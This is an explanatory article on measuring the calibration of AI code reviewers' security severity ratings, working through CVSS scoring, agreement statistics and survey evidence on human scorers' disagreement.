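# How well calibrated are AI code reviewers' severity judgments?

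## What a severity rating is and what depends on it

A severity rating is a judgement of how much harm a software security flaw could do, usually given as low, medium, high or critical. Security analysts and software vendors used to make these judgements by hand. AI reviewers are tools that use large language models to read source code or proposed code changes and report defects. They now apply the same four ratings to their findings, meaning the defects they report, whether or not those prove real. People often act on a rating before anyone has checked it, so it matters whether an AI reviewer's "critical" means the same as a competent analyst's.

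In February 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a way past the login of Rocket.Chat, an open-source chat server that organisations run for their own staff. The server compared each visitor's access token with the tokens in its database but never checked that the visitor had sent plain text. An attacker could instead send a database condition, roughly "any token that isn't empty", and the server would match it to the first token on file, typically the administrator's. *ANT-2026-GEM3N3N3 · rocketchat/rocket.chat* (2026), Anthropic's public record of the finding, shows that Claude rated the flaw critical, as did the project's maintainers, who decide how to rate and fix its flaws.

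The severity label matters mostly because there are more findings than people can review. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. The outside security firms that Anthropic hires had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. These firms triage the findings, which means they check whether each one is real, rate it and decide what happens next. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high findings, and Claude's own rating is the only one available until someone else rates the finding, so a serious flaw that Claude wrongly rates low may wait a long time for human review.

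Companies run the same kind of queue on their own code. AWS's *Severity ratings and CVSS metrics*, part of the manual for Amazon's Security Agent, ties a critical badge to immediate action and a medium one to a "reasonable timeframe". A team can also set its build system to refuse any code change with a finding at or above a chosen band, in which case the label stops a programmer's work with no human in between. Disclosure can depend on it too, since some policies set their deadlines by severity. (For Rocket.Chat, Anthropic wrote to the maintainers on 19 February, they released a patch on 22 April, and Anthropic published the details on 17 August.)

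Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* that overestimating a flaw's severity can send staff to the wrong repair, while underestimating it can leave a dangerous flaw unpatched for too long.

### Where the label comes from

An AI reviewer starts with a whole codebase or the lines a programmer proposes to change. It reads the code, tracing data from where outsiders can supply it to where it could do damage, and lists the problems it suspects. In many tools, a second pass then tries to refute each one. The remaining problems go into a structured report, which includes a severity field.

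Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the help page for its commercial reviewer, describes this sequence. Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, a description of the project's likely attackers and exposures. It then scans the code, reviews its own findings critically, and reports those that remain, each with a title, severity, category, location, evidence, suggested fix and explanation of the attack. Claude judges severity against written criteria and the threat model. Two scans of the same code can return different results, which Anthropic attributes to the design.

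Claude Security assigns the severity band directly. A finding is critical if anyone can exploit it over the network without a login, action by a victim or special conditions, and can both read and change data. The same flaw is high if the attacker needs a login. Other tools fill in a vector, which is a list of standard answers about the flaw. A formula turns those answers into a number, and the number into a band. Amazon's Security Agent gives every finding a band and adds a vector to those from its penetration tests (simulated attacks).

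If a reviewer gives a vector instead of a bare label, someone testing the reviewer can see which answer was wrong, not just that the label was wrong.

### The eight answers behind a CVSS score

The standard system for rating a vulnerability's severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. In version 3.1, which many records still use, the base score depends on eight metrics, seven of which have numerical weights.

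| Metric | What it records | Answers and weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
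| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other components | Unchanged or changed; no weight |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
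| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can take the service down | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Unlike the other metrics, Scope selects which version of the formula applies. When it is "changed", the weights for low and high privileges also rise, to 0.68 and 0.5. A flaw that allows escape from a sandbox onto the host machine, for example, changes scope.

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. A score of 0.0 means no severity.

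The base score leaves out the user's own environment. FIRST defines it as the reasonable worst case across different deployments, and if an attack works only in a particular configuration, the scorer has to assume that configuration. For example, the Rocket.Chat flaw affects only servers configured to use OAuth, a standard for granting access between services, but the base score is the same whether or not a server uses OAuth.

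Users are supposed to correct for this with a second set of "environmental" metrics. For instance, a company that keeps its chat server on an isolated network might change the attack vector from network to adjacent. But published scores are typically only base scores.

Claude Security's severity rating, by contrast, reflects how exploitable a flaw is in the customer's codebase, and the customer can edit the threat model to describe how the software runs and who can reach it. The rating therefore resembles an environmental score more than a base score. If a tester finds a gap between the rating and a published base score, some of that gap may come from the different definitions rather than bad judgement.

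### One score worked in full

The Rocket.Chat flaw has the identifier CVE-2026-29198. A CVE is the public identifier for a known vulnerability, issued by an authorised organisation called a CNA. The CNA is often the software's vendor, but here it was HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes. A CNA may attach its own score to the CVE record, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds scores and other data. One flaw can therefore have ratings from the AI reviewer, a triage firm, the maintainer, the CNA and NVD.

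OSV's *CVE-2026-29198* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives the flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8. Its vector describes how the attack is carried out as AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, the scope as S:U, and the damage as C:H/I:H/A:H.

In plain words, an attacker anywhere on the network, with no special conditions, no account and no help from a victim, gets complete control over confidentiality, integrity and availability, all within one security boundary. The calculation has two halves. The impact half first combines the three kinds of damage:

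1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The exploitability half multiplies the weights of the first four metrics:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76. FIRST's rule is to round up to the next tenth, never down, so the score is 9.8. (When scope is changed, a different impact equation applies, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, and the result stops at 10.)

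Now suppose that the attacker needed an ordinary user account. The weight for privileges drops from 0.85 to 0.62, exploitability drops to 2.84, and the sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. One different answer has moved the flaw from critical to high. The same arithmetic for other single changes gives:

| Single change to the vector | Exploitability | Impact | Score | Band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
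| No change | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Attack vector: adjacent | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 | High |
| Attack vector: physical | 0.91 | 5.87 | 6.8 | Medium |
| Attack complexity: high | 2.22 | 5.87 | 8.1 | High |
| Privileges required: low | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 | High |
| Privileges required: high | 1.23 | 5.87 | 7.2 | High |
| User interaction: required | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 | High |
| Scope: changed | 3.89 | 6.05 | 10.0 | Critical |
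| Availability: none | 3.89 | 5.18 | 9.1 | Critical |

Any single change that makes this flaw harder to exploit takes it out of the critical band, but removing one whole category of damage does not. A reviewer will therefore get the band wrong more easily by misjudging who can reach the code than by misjudging whether the attacker can also crash the server. Claude Security's written criteria give much the same result. A flaw with no obstacles to exploitation that lets the attacker read and change data scores 9.1, even if availability is unaffected. If the attacker can only read data, it scores 7.5, which is high.

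The table also shows three different answers leading to 8.8. There are 2,592 possible base vectors and at most 101 possible scores, so two raters can give the same score while disagreeing about the flaw. Wunder and colleagues found that human scorers often choose different answers for the same vulnerability.

The exact positions of the band edges don't mean much. A committee at FIRST sorted real vulnerabilities into the four groups by judgement, then adjusted the formula's parameters until the scores roughly matched. It accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination that the committee regarded as high may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A build can pass or fail on the difference between 8.8 and 9.0, which is smaller than that tolerance.

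A fixed formula converts the vector to a score, so software should do the calculation. Language models sometimes get it wrong. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B both gave 9.8 for a vector whose correct score is 10.0 (the "scope: changed" row above). DeepSeek-R1 used an imperfectly recalled value from an "official calculator", and LLaMA used an invented weight for scope. Recomputing the score from the model's own vector removes these errors and leaves only those in the answers that make up the vector.

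### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps the four bands but changes much of the scoring behind them, which now uses eleven base metrics. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that an attack needs but that are not deliberate defences, such as winning a race between two processes. Attack complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must get around. User interaction is rated as none, passive (the victim visits a page that already contains the malicious content) or active (the victim imports a file or dismisses a warning). Scorers no longer rate scope, and instead rate the three kinds of damage twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack harms.

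The scoring method also no longer uses multiplication. FIRST divided about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and built a lookup table from the experts' ranking. A vector's score is its group's entry in the table, minus a small adjustment for its position within the group. FIRST also wants people to write "CVSS-B" beside a score that uses only base metrics, so that readers don't mistake it for one that accounts for current threats or the user's environment.

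Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. Another Rocket.Chat flaw, which let people log in with any password, scores 9.3 under version 4.0 in OSV's *CVE-2026-28514* (2026) and 9.8 under version 3.1 in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-28514* (2026). Both scores are rated critical, and both vectors describe a remote attack with no obstacles and total damage. A tester who compared the raw numbers would mistake the half-point difference between versions for a rater's error.

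### Validity, confidence and likelihood of attack

A reviewer who rates a flaw's severity assumes that the flaw exists. Whether it does is a separate question, called validity, and a reviewer can be good at judging one and bad at judging the other. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed for Anthropic. That high rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It also doesn't measure severity judgment, since it would be the same if Claude had labelled every finding critical. False alarms complicate a test of severity too, because a flaw that doesn't exist has no correct severity band.

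Confidence is how sure the reviewer is of a finding. Qodex's *Severity model*, a tool maker's documentation, rates it separately from severity, so a finding can be critical with lower confidence or low-severity with high confidence. Keeping the two separate matters because if a reviewer marks a doubtful critical flaw as medium, nobody can tell that label from a confident medium. Not every tool gives a tester both values. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, mentions both ratings, but the newer help page lists a severity field and no separate confidence rating. CVSS 3.1 has a metric for confidence in a report, but it isn't part of the base score.

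People probably confuse severity most often with the likelihood of attack. The exploitability half of a CVSS score measures how easy an attack would be for someone who already knows about the flaw, not how likely one is. Watchstack's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) lists the any-password flaw in Rocket.Chat with a CVSS score of 9.3 and an exploit probability of 0.50%. The second figure comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. The two numbers don't conflict, because they measure different things. Wunder and colleagues note that FIRST itself says CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk.

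Version 3.1 does let users adjust for the state of attack code, again outside the base score, but the adjustment is small. If no working attack exists, the multiplier is 0.91, which lowers a score of 9.8 to 8.92. That rounds up to 9.0, so the flaw is still rated critical.

Some tools deliberately include likelihood in the severity label. Oneleet's *Severity and confidence*, the documentation for another code scanner, defines severity as a risk score that combines how likely someone is to find and exploit the flaw with how much damage would follow. This is a reasonable definition, but a scanner that follows it perfectly will still disagree with CVSS on damaging flaws that few attackers would find, and a tester who treats CVSS scores as the correct answers will count those disagreements as mistakes.

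## Choosing measures of calibration

In the loose sense, a reviewer is well calibrated if its severity bands match the reference ratings, which a tester treats as correct. Forecasters use a stricter sense, in which the things a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A bare severity band has no probability attached, so a test of bare bands can only measure calibration in the loose sense. The choice of measure still matters a lot, because the same reviewer can score well on one measure and badly on another.

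### Two reviewers with the same accuracy

Suppose two AI reviewers rate the same 100 real flaws. By the reference, 20 of them are low, 40 medium, 30 high and 10 critical. A confusion matrix is a table of one rater's bands against the other's. Reviewer A's looks like this:

| Reference | A: low | A: medium | A: high | A: critical | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
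| Medium | 5 | 29 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| High | 0 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

The diagonal holds the correct ratings, with overratings to its right and underratings to its left. Reviewer A gets 70 right, 15 one band too high and 15 one band too low. Reviewer B also gets 70 right, but all 30 of its errors are one band too high:

| Reference | B: low | B: medium | B: high | B: critical | Total |
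| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Medium | 0 | 26 | 14 | 0 | 40 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 34 | 36 | 18 | 100 |

Number the bands from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and call the reviewer's band *a* and the reference band *r*. The simplest measure is exact agreement:

Exact agreement = findings with a = r ÷ all findings

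Both reviewers score 70%. This figure is the relevant one when each severity band triggers its own treatment, such as a repair deadline, and nobody checks the label first.

Agreement within one band = findings where a and r differ by at most 1 ÷ all findings

Both score 100%. This measure suits rough sorting, where a person will rate the finding again and the first rating only needs to avoid gross errors, such as marking a critical flaw low.

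Mean signed error = sum of (a − r) ÷ all findings

This is the first measure on which the two reviewers differ. A's errors cancel out, so it scores 0, while B scores +0.30 because it rates flaws an average of 0.3 bands too high. A manager needs this number to staff the urgent queue or decide which band should block a code change.

A reviewer can make many errors and still have a mean signed error of 0, as reviewer A shows, so a tester should also report the shares of overrated and underrated findings. The measure also treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from high to critical. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, point out that any distance between ordered categories is arbitrary. The result also depends on the mix of flaws, since nobody can overrate a critical one. A reviewer that answered "medium"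 for all 100 flaws would score −0.30 and appear to have a habit of underrating, even though it had not judged the severity of any flaw.

### The same accuracy in a repair queue

A team that fixes critical findings first gets a queue of 10 from reviewer A. That matches the number of critical flaws, but only 6 of the flaws in the queue are critical, because reviewer A rated the other 4 critical flaws as high. Reviewer B gives the team a queue of 18, containing all 10 critical flaws and 8 high ones.

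Whether B's queue is better depends on how much the team can fix. If the team can handle all 18 items, it repairs every critical flaw. If it can handle only ten and picks them at random, it repairs 5.6 critical flaws on average, slightly fewer than the six it would repair with A's list.

The results are similar for a build system that blocks every change with a high or critical finding. If each flaw is in a separate change, the system blocks 40 changes using A's ratings, six of them for flaws that are really medium, and lets six high flaws through. Using B's ratings, it blocks 54 changes, 14 of them for flaws that are really medium, and lets no high or critical flaws through. Which set of ratings is worse depends on how much each kind of error harms the team.

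Feng and colleagues argue that symmetric noise makes triage gradually worse, whereas systematic inflation reorders the queue without any visible sign. That seems only partly right. Reviewer A's noise also reorders the queue, by putting four high flaws ahead of four critical ones. If B had raised every flaw by exactly one band, the order would have stayed the same, except that high and critical flaws would have merged. B changes the order because it inflates only some flaws. Inflation differs from symmetric noise in its effect on workload. With 1,000 flaws in the same proportions, A would still produce a critical queue of the right length, but B's would be 80 flaws too long.

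### Base rates and kappa

If 60% of the findings in a test are high severity, a reviewer that always answers "high" scores 60% exact agreement without reading any code. If another 25% are medium, 10% critical and 5% low, it also scores 95% agreement within one severity band.

Real test sets have the same problem. Of the 240 bug reports that Feng and colleagues used, 94 were medium, so answering "medium" every time scores 39.17%. The best model they prompted scored 49.58%, only about ten points better. Answering "high" every time would be within one severity band of the correct rating for 214 of the reports, or 89%.

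Agreement within one band is easy to reach when there are only four bands. A rating of "medium" or "high" is within one band of the correct rating for three of the four possible severities. If the flaws are spread evenly across the bands and the reviewer guesses at random, it gets 25% exactly right and 62.5% within one band. The share of findings that miss by two or more bands is a more useful figure.

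Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The plain version, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is exact agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual mix of bands but assigned them at random. To get p_e, multiply the two raters' shares for each band and add up the four products. The reviewer that always answers "high" has p_o = 0.6 and p_e = 0.6 × 1, so its kappa is 0. For reviewer A, p_e is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.30, and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.70 = 0.57.

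Plain kappa counts every miss the same, whereas weighted kappa takes account of its size:

Weighted κ = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Linear weighted kappa measures disagreement as the average number of bands between the two ratings. The quadratic version squares each gap before averaging, so a miss of three bands counts nine times as much as a miss of one. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) notes that the quadratic version is common in research on automated essay scoring and similar tasks. Weighted kappa is useful for comparing reviewers on the same findings when large misses matter more than small ones.

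| Measure | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Always "medium" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Within one band | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Mean signed error | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Plain kappa | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0 |

All three kappas detect the reviewer that always says "medium", but none detects B's inflation, and B even scores slightly higher. B and the reference would agree less often by chance because their mixes of bands differ, so the same 70% agreement gives a higher kappa.

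The table also shows that the word "kappa" alone doesn't specify which statistic was used. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (Li, Gao and Yu, 2023) recomputed the figures in a study of liver tumours. For one radiologist's ratings of 31 cases, the result was 0.57, 0.67 or 0.75, depending on the version of kappa. The original study reported 0.63.

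Kappa can also be very low when raters nearly always agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two tax-law experts scored the form of 28 AI-written summaries from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to 78.6% of the summaries and differed by one point on the rest. The published averages imply that one expert gave 24 fives and four fours, the other gave 26 fives and two fours, and they never both gave a four to the same summary. Two raters who gave fives and fours at those rates would agree 81% of the time by chance, so kappa is −0.11.

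The study treats kappa as unstable in such cases and relies on another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, which was 0.98 for the same scores. But kappa does reflect a real limitation of these scores. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish agreement (how close two ratings are) from reliability (how well the ratings tell different cases apart). The tax experts agreed closely, but because they placed almost every summary at the top of the scale, their scores can't show whether they could tell a good summary from a bad one. A severity test made up almost entirely of high-severity findings has the same defect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds that the effect can also arise when one rater strongly favours one category. A tester should therefore not compare kappas from test sets with different mixes of severity.

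### Repeatability

Repeatability is whether the same reviewer gives the same finding the same band again. It matters most when a scan runs on every code change, because a finding that flips between medium and high will pass one day and block a release the next. To measure it, have the reviewer rate each finding several times, and take the share of pairs of runs that agree:

Repeatability = pairs of runs with the same band ÷ all pairs of runs, averaged over findings

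Suppose five runs rate the same finding high, high, high, critical and critical. These ratings make ten pairs. Three pairs agree on high and one on critical, so repeatability for that finding is 40%.

Low repeatability limits accuracy. If a reviewer's most frequent band for a finding has probability m, two independent runs agree at least m² of the time, and no single reference rating can match more than a fraction m of the runs on average. So a reviewer with 64% repeatability has an expected exact agreement of at most 80% with any fixed set of reference ratings. High repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a reviewer that always answers "medium" is perfectly repeatable.

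In a full code scan, the reviewer has to find the same flaw again before its severity labels can be compared across runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical AI scans of Pillow, a Python image library. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together, the scans flagged 243 distinct places in the code, only 56 of which appeared in all ten.

The security company Snyk found that whether a finding recurs across repeated runs depends heavily on the kind of finding. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on small JavaScript applications. Of the 158 findings that matched one from Snyk's conventional scanner, 134 recurred in all five runs, compared with only 22 of the 161 that didn't match. The scoring ignored severity, so these figures don't show whether the models rated a flaw the same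 way each time.

If a tester compares severity labels only for findings that recur across runs, most of those findings will be clear-cut flaws, and the tester will probably overstate how repeatable the labels are. It's better to save each finding, remove its label, and ask the reviewer to rate it again. The tester can then report the recurrence rate separately.

### Calibration in the forecaster's sense

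*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) illustrates the strict test with a model that is 70% confident in each of ten answers, which is perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right. The nearest equivalent for severity labels is to read down a column of the confusion matrix and find, for example, what share of the findings labelled critical are in fact critical. That share is six of ten (60%) for reviewer A and ten of 18 (56%) for reviewer B. Someone deciding whether to drop other work for a critical finding needs this number more than overall accuracy.

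Neither share shows good or bad calibration in the strict sense, though, because the label "critical" doesn't state a probability to compare the share with. If A had given each of those ten findings a 60% chance of being critical, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, but at 95% it would be badly overconfident.

So suppose that another reviewer does give a probability, for each of the 100 flaws, that the reference rating is high or critical:

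| Stated probability | Findings | Actually high or critical | Observed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) credits the diagram to Murphy and Winkler in 1977 and explains that a point below the diagonal means the model predicts too high a probability. Here two points lie on the diagonal, but the third is well below it, with a stated probability of 90% and an observed share of 70%. A team could take this reviewer's less confident judgments at face value but should treat a stated 90% as closer to 70%.

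Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed share, weighted by the number of findings in each group:

ECE = 0.30 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.30 × 0 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.06

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the flaw really is high or critical and 0 if it isn't:

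Brier score = sum of (p − y)² ÷ all findings = 0.186

Zero is best for both. But a low ECE is easy to get. Forty of the 100 flaws are high or critical, so a reviewer that said "40%" every time would have an ECE of exactly 0 and be useless for sorting. Its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than 0.186. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives a formula that shows why:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

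Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps, so in this formula a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed shares spread around the overall 40%. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of flaws. The reviewer in the table gets 0.012 − 0.066 + 0.240. A reviewer that always says "40%" gets 0 − 0 + 0.240, because it is calibrated but doesn't tell flaws apart.

In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) count how many of ten probability ranges a model uses, and disregard its expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score if it uses only one. They warn that ECE changes with the choice of ranges, especially in small samples, and that the Brier score needs no ranges but mixes accuracy with calibration. They report both measures, and a test of severity judgments should too.

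A tester can often get a probability by asking the model for one. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had models write code and then asked them, in a separate request, how likely it was to be secure. One of their measures, the share of all answers that are wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%, would carry over well to severity. It is 9% in the table above. They caution that stated confidence may reflect habits of language more than real uncertainty. The alternatives are to use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output, which not every provider exposes, or to run the model many times and count how often it gives each answer, which is expensive.

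The probability also has to be about the severity band. Anthropic's open-source review prompt, *security-review.md*, has the model score its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10 and drop anything below 8. That score is about whether the flaw is real, not whether its severity band is right, and the required report format omits it. Ideally, the reviewer would give four probabilities per finding, one for each band. Lane describes checking each category separately, so that overconfidence about one band can't hide underconfidence about another.

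### False alarms and other awkward cases

The two reviewers above rated only real flaws, but an actual scan also produces false alarms. These have no correct severity band, so they don't belong in the matrix. Suppose reviewer C reports 120 findings, of which 20 are false, and rates 70 of the 100 real ones correctly. Reviewer D reports 120 real flaws and also rates 70 correctly. If false alarms count as wrong ratings, both score 58%. But C rated 70% of the real flaws correctly, as A and B did, and needs a better check on whether flaws exist. D needs better severity criteria. It also helps to count false alarms by band, because 20 of them do more damage when labeled critical than when labeled low.

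A finding that is missing from the answer key isn't necessarily false. On one of the test applications that Tal and colleagues used, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database query. The function only logged the query and returned an empty list, so this was a false alarm. On another application, all 25 runs again reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had not. Here the code did run the query, and Tal and colleagues concluded that their own product probably had a gap. A person has to check such findings before counting them as true or false.

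Some triage records already partly separate false findings from real ones. Anthropic's Claude Security lets customers dismiss a finding as a "false positive", "accepted risk" or "duplicate", among other reasons. An accepted risk is still a real flaw, so it belongs in the matrix, and a duplicate should count only once.

The score can also change a lot depending on how unusable answers are handled. In one setup that Feng and colleagues tested, the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 19.17% when refusals and off-topic replies counted as wrong, and 34.59% when they were left out. Flaws the reviewer missed don't appear in the matrix, so a reviewer that finds only obvious flaws may look better at rating severity than it is.

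### What a test should report

Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting one raw measure and one corrected for chance, with confidence intervals and the distribution of cases over the scale. They advise against the popular tables that label kappa values "fair" or "substantial", because the cut-offs are subjective. For agreement between raters, they prefer linearly weighted kappa.

The intervals are wider than people tend to expect. With 100 findings, 70% exact agreement has a 95% interval of about 61% to 79%. The interval for Reviewer B's mean signed error of +0.30 is about +0.21 to +0.39, so 100 findings are enough to establish that B inflates severity. They are too few to estimate accuracy on the critical label closely, since ten right out of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

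These intervals assume that findings are independent, but findings from the same codebase usually aren't. *From Judgments to Issues* handles the same problem by resampling whole court judgments, each with all its issues, and recalculating the score 10,000 times. A severity test can resample whole codebases in the same way.

A usable report on a severity test fits on one page:

- the confusion matrix in counts, from which anyone can recompute the agreement figures
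- exact agreement with its interval, next to the score of the best constant answer
- mean signed error, with the shares rated too high, too low, and wrong by two bands or more
- linear weighted kappa, named as such
- repeatability of the rating and, separately, how often the same findings recur
- false alarms by band, with counts of unresolved findings and unusable answers
- the Brier score, ECE and a reliability diagram, if the reviewer states probabilities

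## How far human scorers agree with each other

All the measures in the previous section compare a reviewer with reference ratings that people assigned. If two competent people often choose different severity bands for the same flaw, no reviewer can match both.

The best evidence on how often human scorers disagree is the survey by Wunder and colleagues. In the winter of 2020/21, they asked 196 CVSS users, with a median of five years' experience with the system, to score flaws under version 3.1. They split eight flaws between two groups, so each person scored four from short written descriptions.

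Two of the eight were cross-site scripting flaws in Open edX, an online course platform. These let an attacker run code in another user's browser. The "reflected" one requires the victim to click a crafted link, while in the "stored" one the code sits in a file on the site. The third was an SQL injection in Cisco management software. Two more were memory errors that a malicious PDF triggers in Adobe Acrobat or Google Chrome. The sixth was in Android banking apps that didn't check a server's certificate, so a "man in the middle" of the connection could impersonate the bank.

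The last two are missing precautions, and an attacker can't exploit either one by itself. In one, a Cisco server reveals its software version (banner disclosure). In the other, a Synology router omits the HttpOnly flag, a setting that keeps scripts from reading a login cookie.

The counts below are from the study's data release, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results* (2023). The last column, calculated from them, is the chance that two randomly chosen scorers picked the same band.

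| Flaw | Published band | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Two scorers agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflected scripting | Medium | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| Stored scripting | Medium | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| SQL injection | High | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Banner disclosure | Medium | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
| Acrobat PDF | High | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
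| Chrome PDF | High | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
| Man in the middle | High | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| Missing HttpOnly flag | Medium | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

On average, two scorers agreed 41% of the time. Chance alone would produce 35%, so kappa is only about 0.09. Kappa is low partly because all eight flaws are medium or high, which leaves little variety for the scorers to detect. Still, 92% of the ratings were within one band of the published one.

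These figures probably understate how well people agree on ordinary flaws. Wunder and colleagues chose types of flaw that experts had told them cause disagreement. Their participants also worked alone, but at work a median of three people take part in scoring a flaw. Of the 196 participants, 107 said that others always or often check their scores.

An older survey picked most of the flaws for scoring at random and found somewhat better agreement. In Holm and Afridi's *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2015), as Wunder and colleagues summarise it, 384 participants each scored ten flaws, and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from NVD's. The other 62% matched, compared with 55% that matched the published band in the newer survey. But Holm and Afridi used CVSS version 2, for which NVD had only three bands, and having fewer bands makes agreement easier.

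Human scorers agree with each other on the eight flaws 41% of the time, but an AI reviewer could agree with them more often by never giving an unusual answer. If it gave each flaw its most popular band, it would match 432 of the 784 individual ratings, or 55%. No fixed set of labels can match more, so a tester who uses one person's ratings as the reference might report 55% agreement for a perfect reviewer.

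### Where the answers diverge

Wunder and colleagues concentrated on three CVSS metrics: attack vector, user interaction and scope. They took the correct answers from FIRST's published examples.

Participants did worst on Scope, which records whether the damage crosses a security boundary. For each of the five flaws they examined, between 35% and 39% said that it did. By FIRST's examples, that answer is correct for the two scripting flaws and wrong for the SQL injection and the two PDF flaws. The participants' answers therefore barely depended on which flaw they were scoring, and one participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing a coin 10 times.

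For the PDF flaws, scorers had to decide whether a malicious file that arrives by email is a network attack or a local one. For Chrome, 70 of 99 people correctly chose network. For Acrobat, 59 correctly chose local and 39 chose network. Scorers also disagreed about user interaction: 73 of 97 said the reflected scripting flaw requires it, but only 57 said the same of the stored one. "Required" is correct for both, because FIRST counts a visit to the infected page as interaction in its examples.

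One such answer can change the severity band. The man-in-the-middle flaw has a published score of 7.4. The score drops to 6.8, which is medium, if a scorer thinks either that the victim has to do something (as 46 of 99 did) or that the attacker has to be on a neighbouring network (as 29 did).

### The same person nine months later

Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants scored four flaws, two of which they had already scored the first time. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them gave different severity ratings. That sounds as if people changed two-thirds of their ratings, but the study's own table shows otherwise:

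| Flaw | Same band | Lower | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Banner disclosure | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Acrobat PDF | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing HttpOnly flag | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 67 | 24 | 27 |

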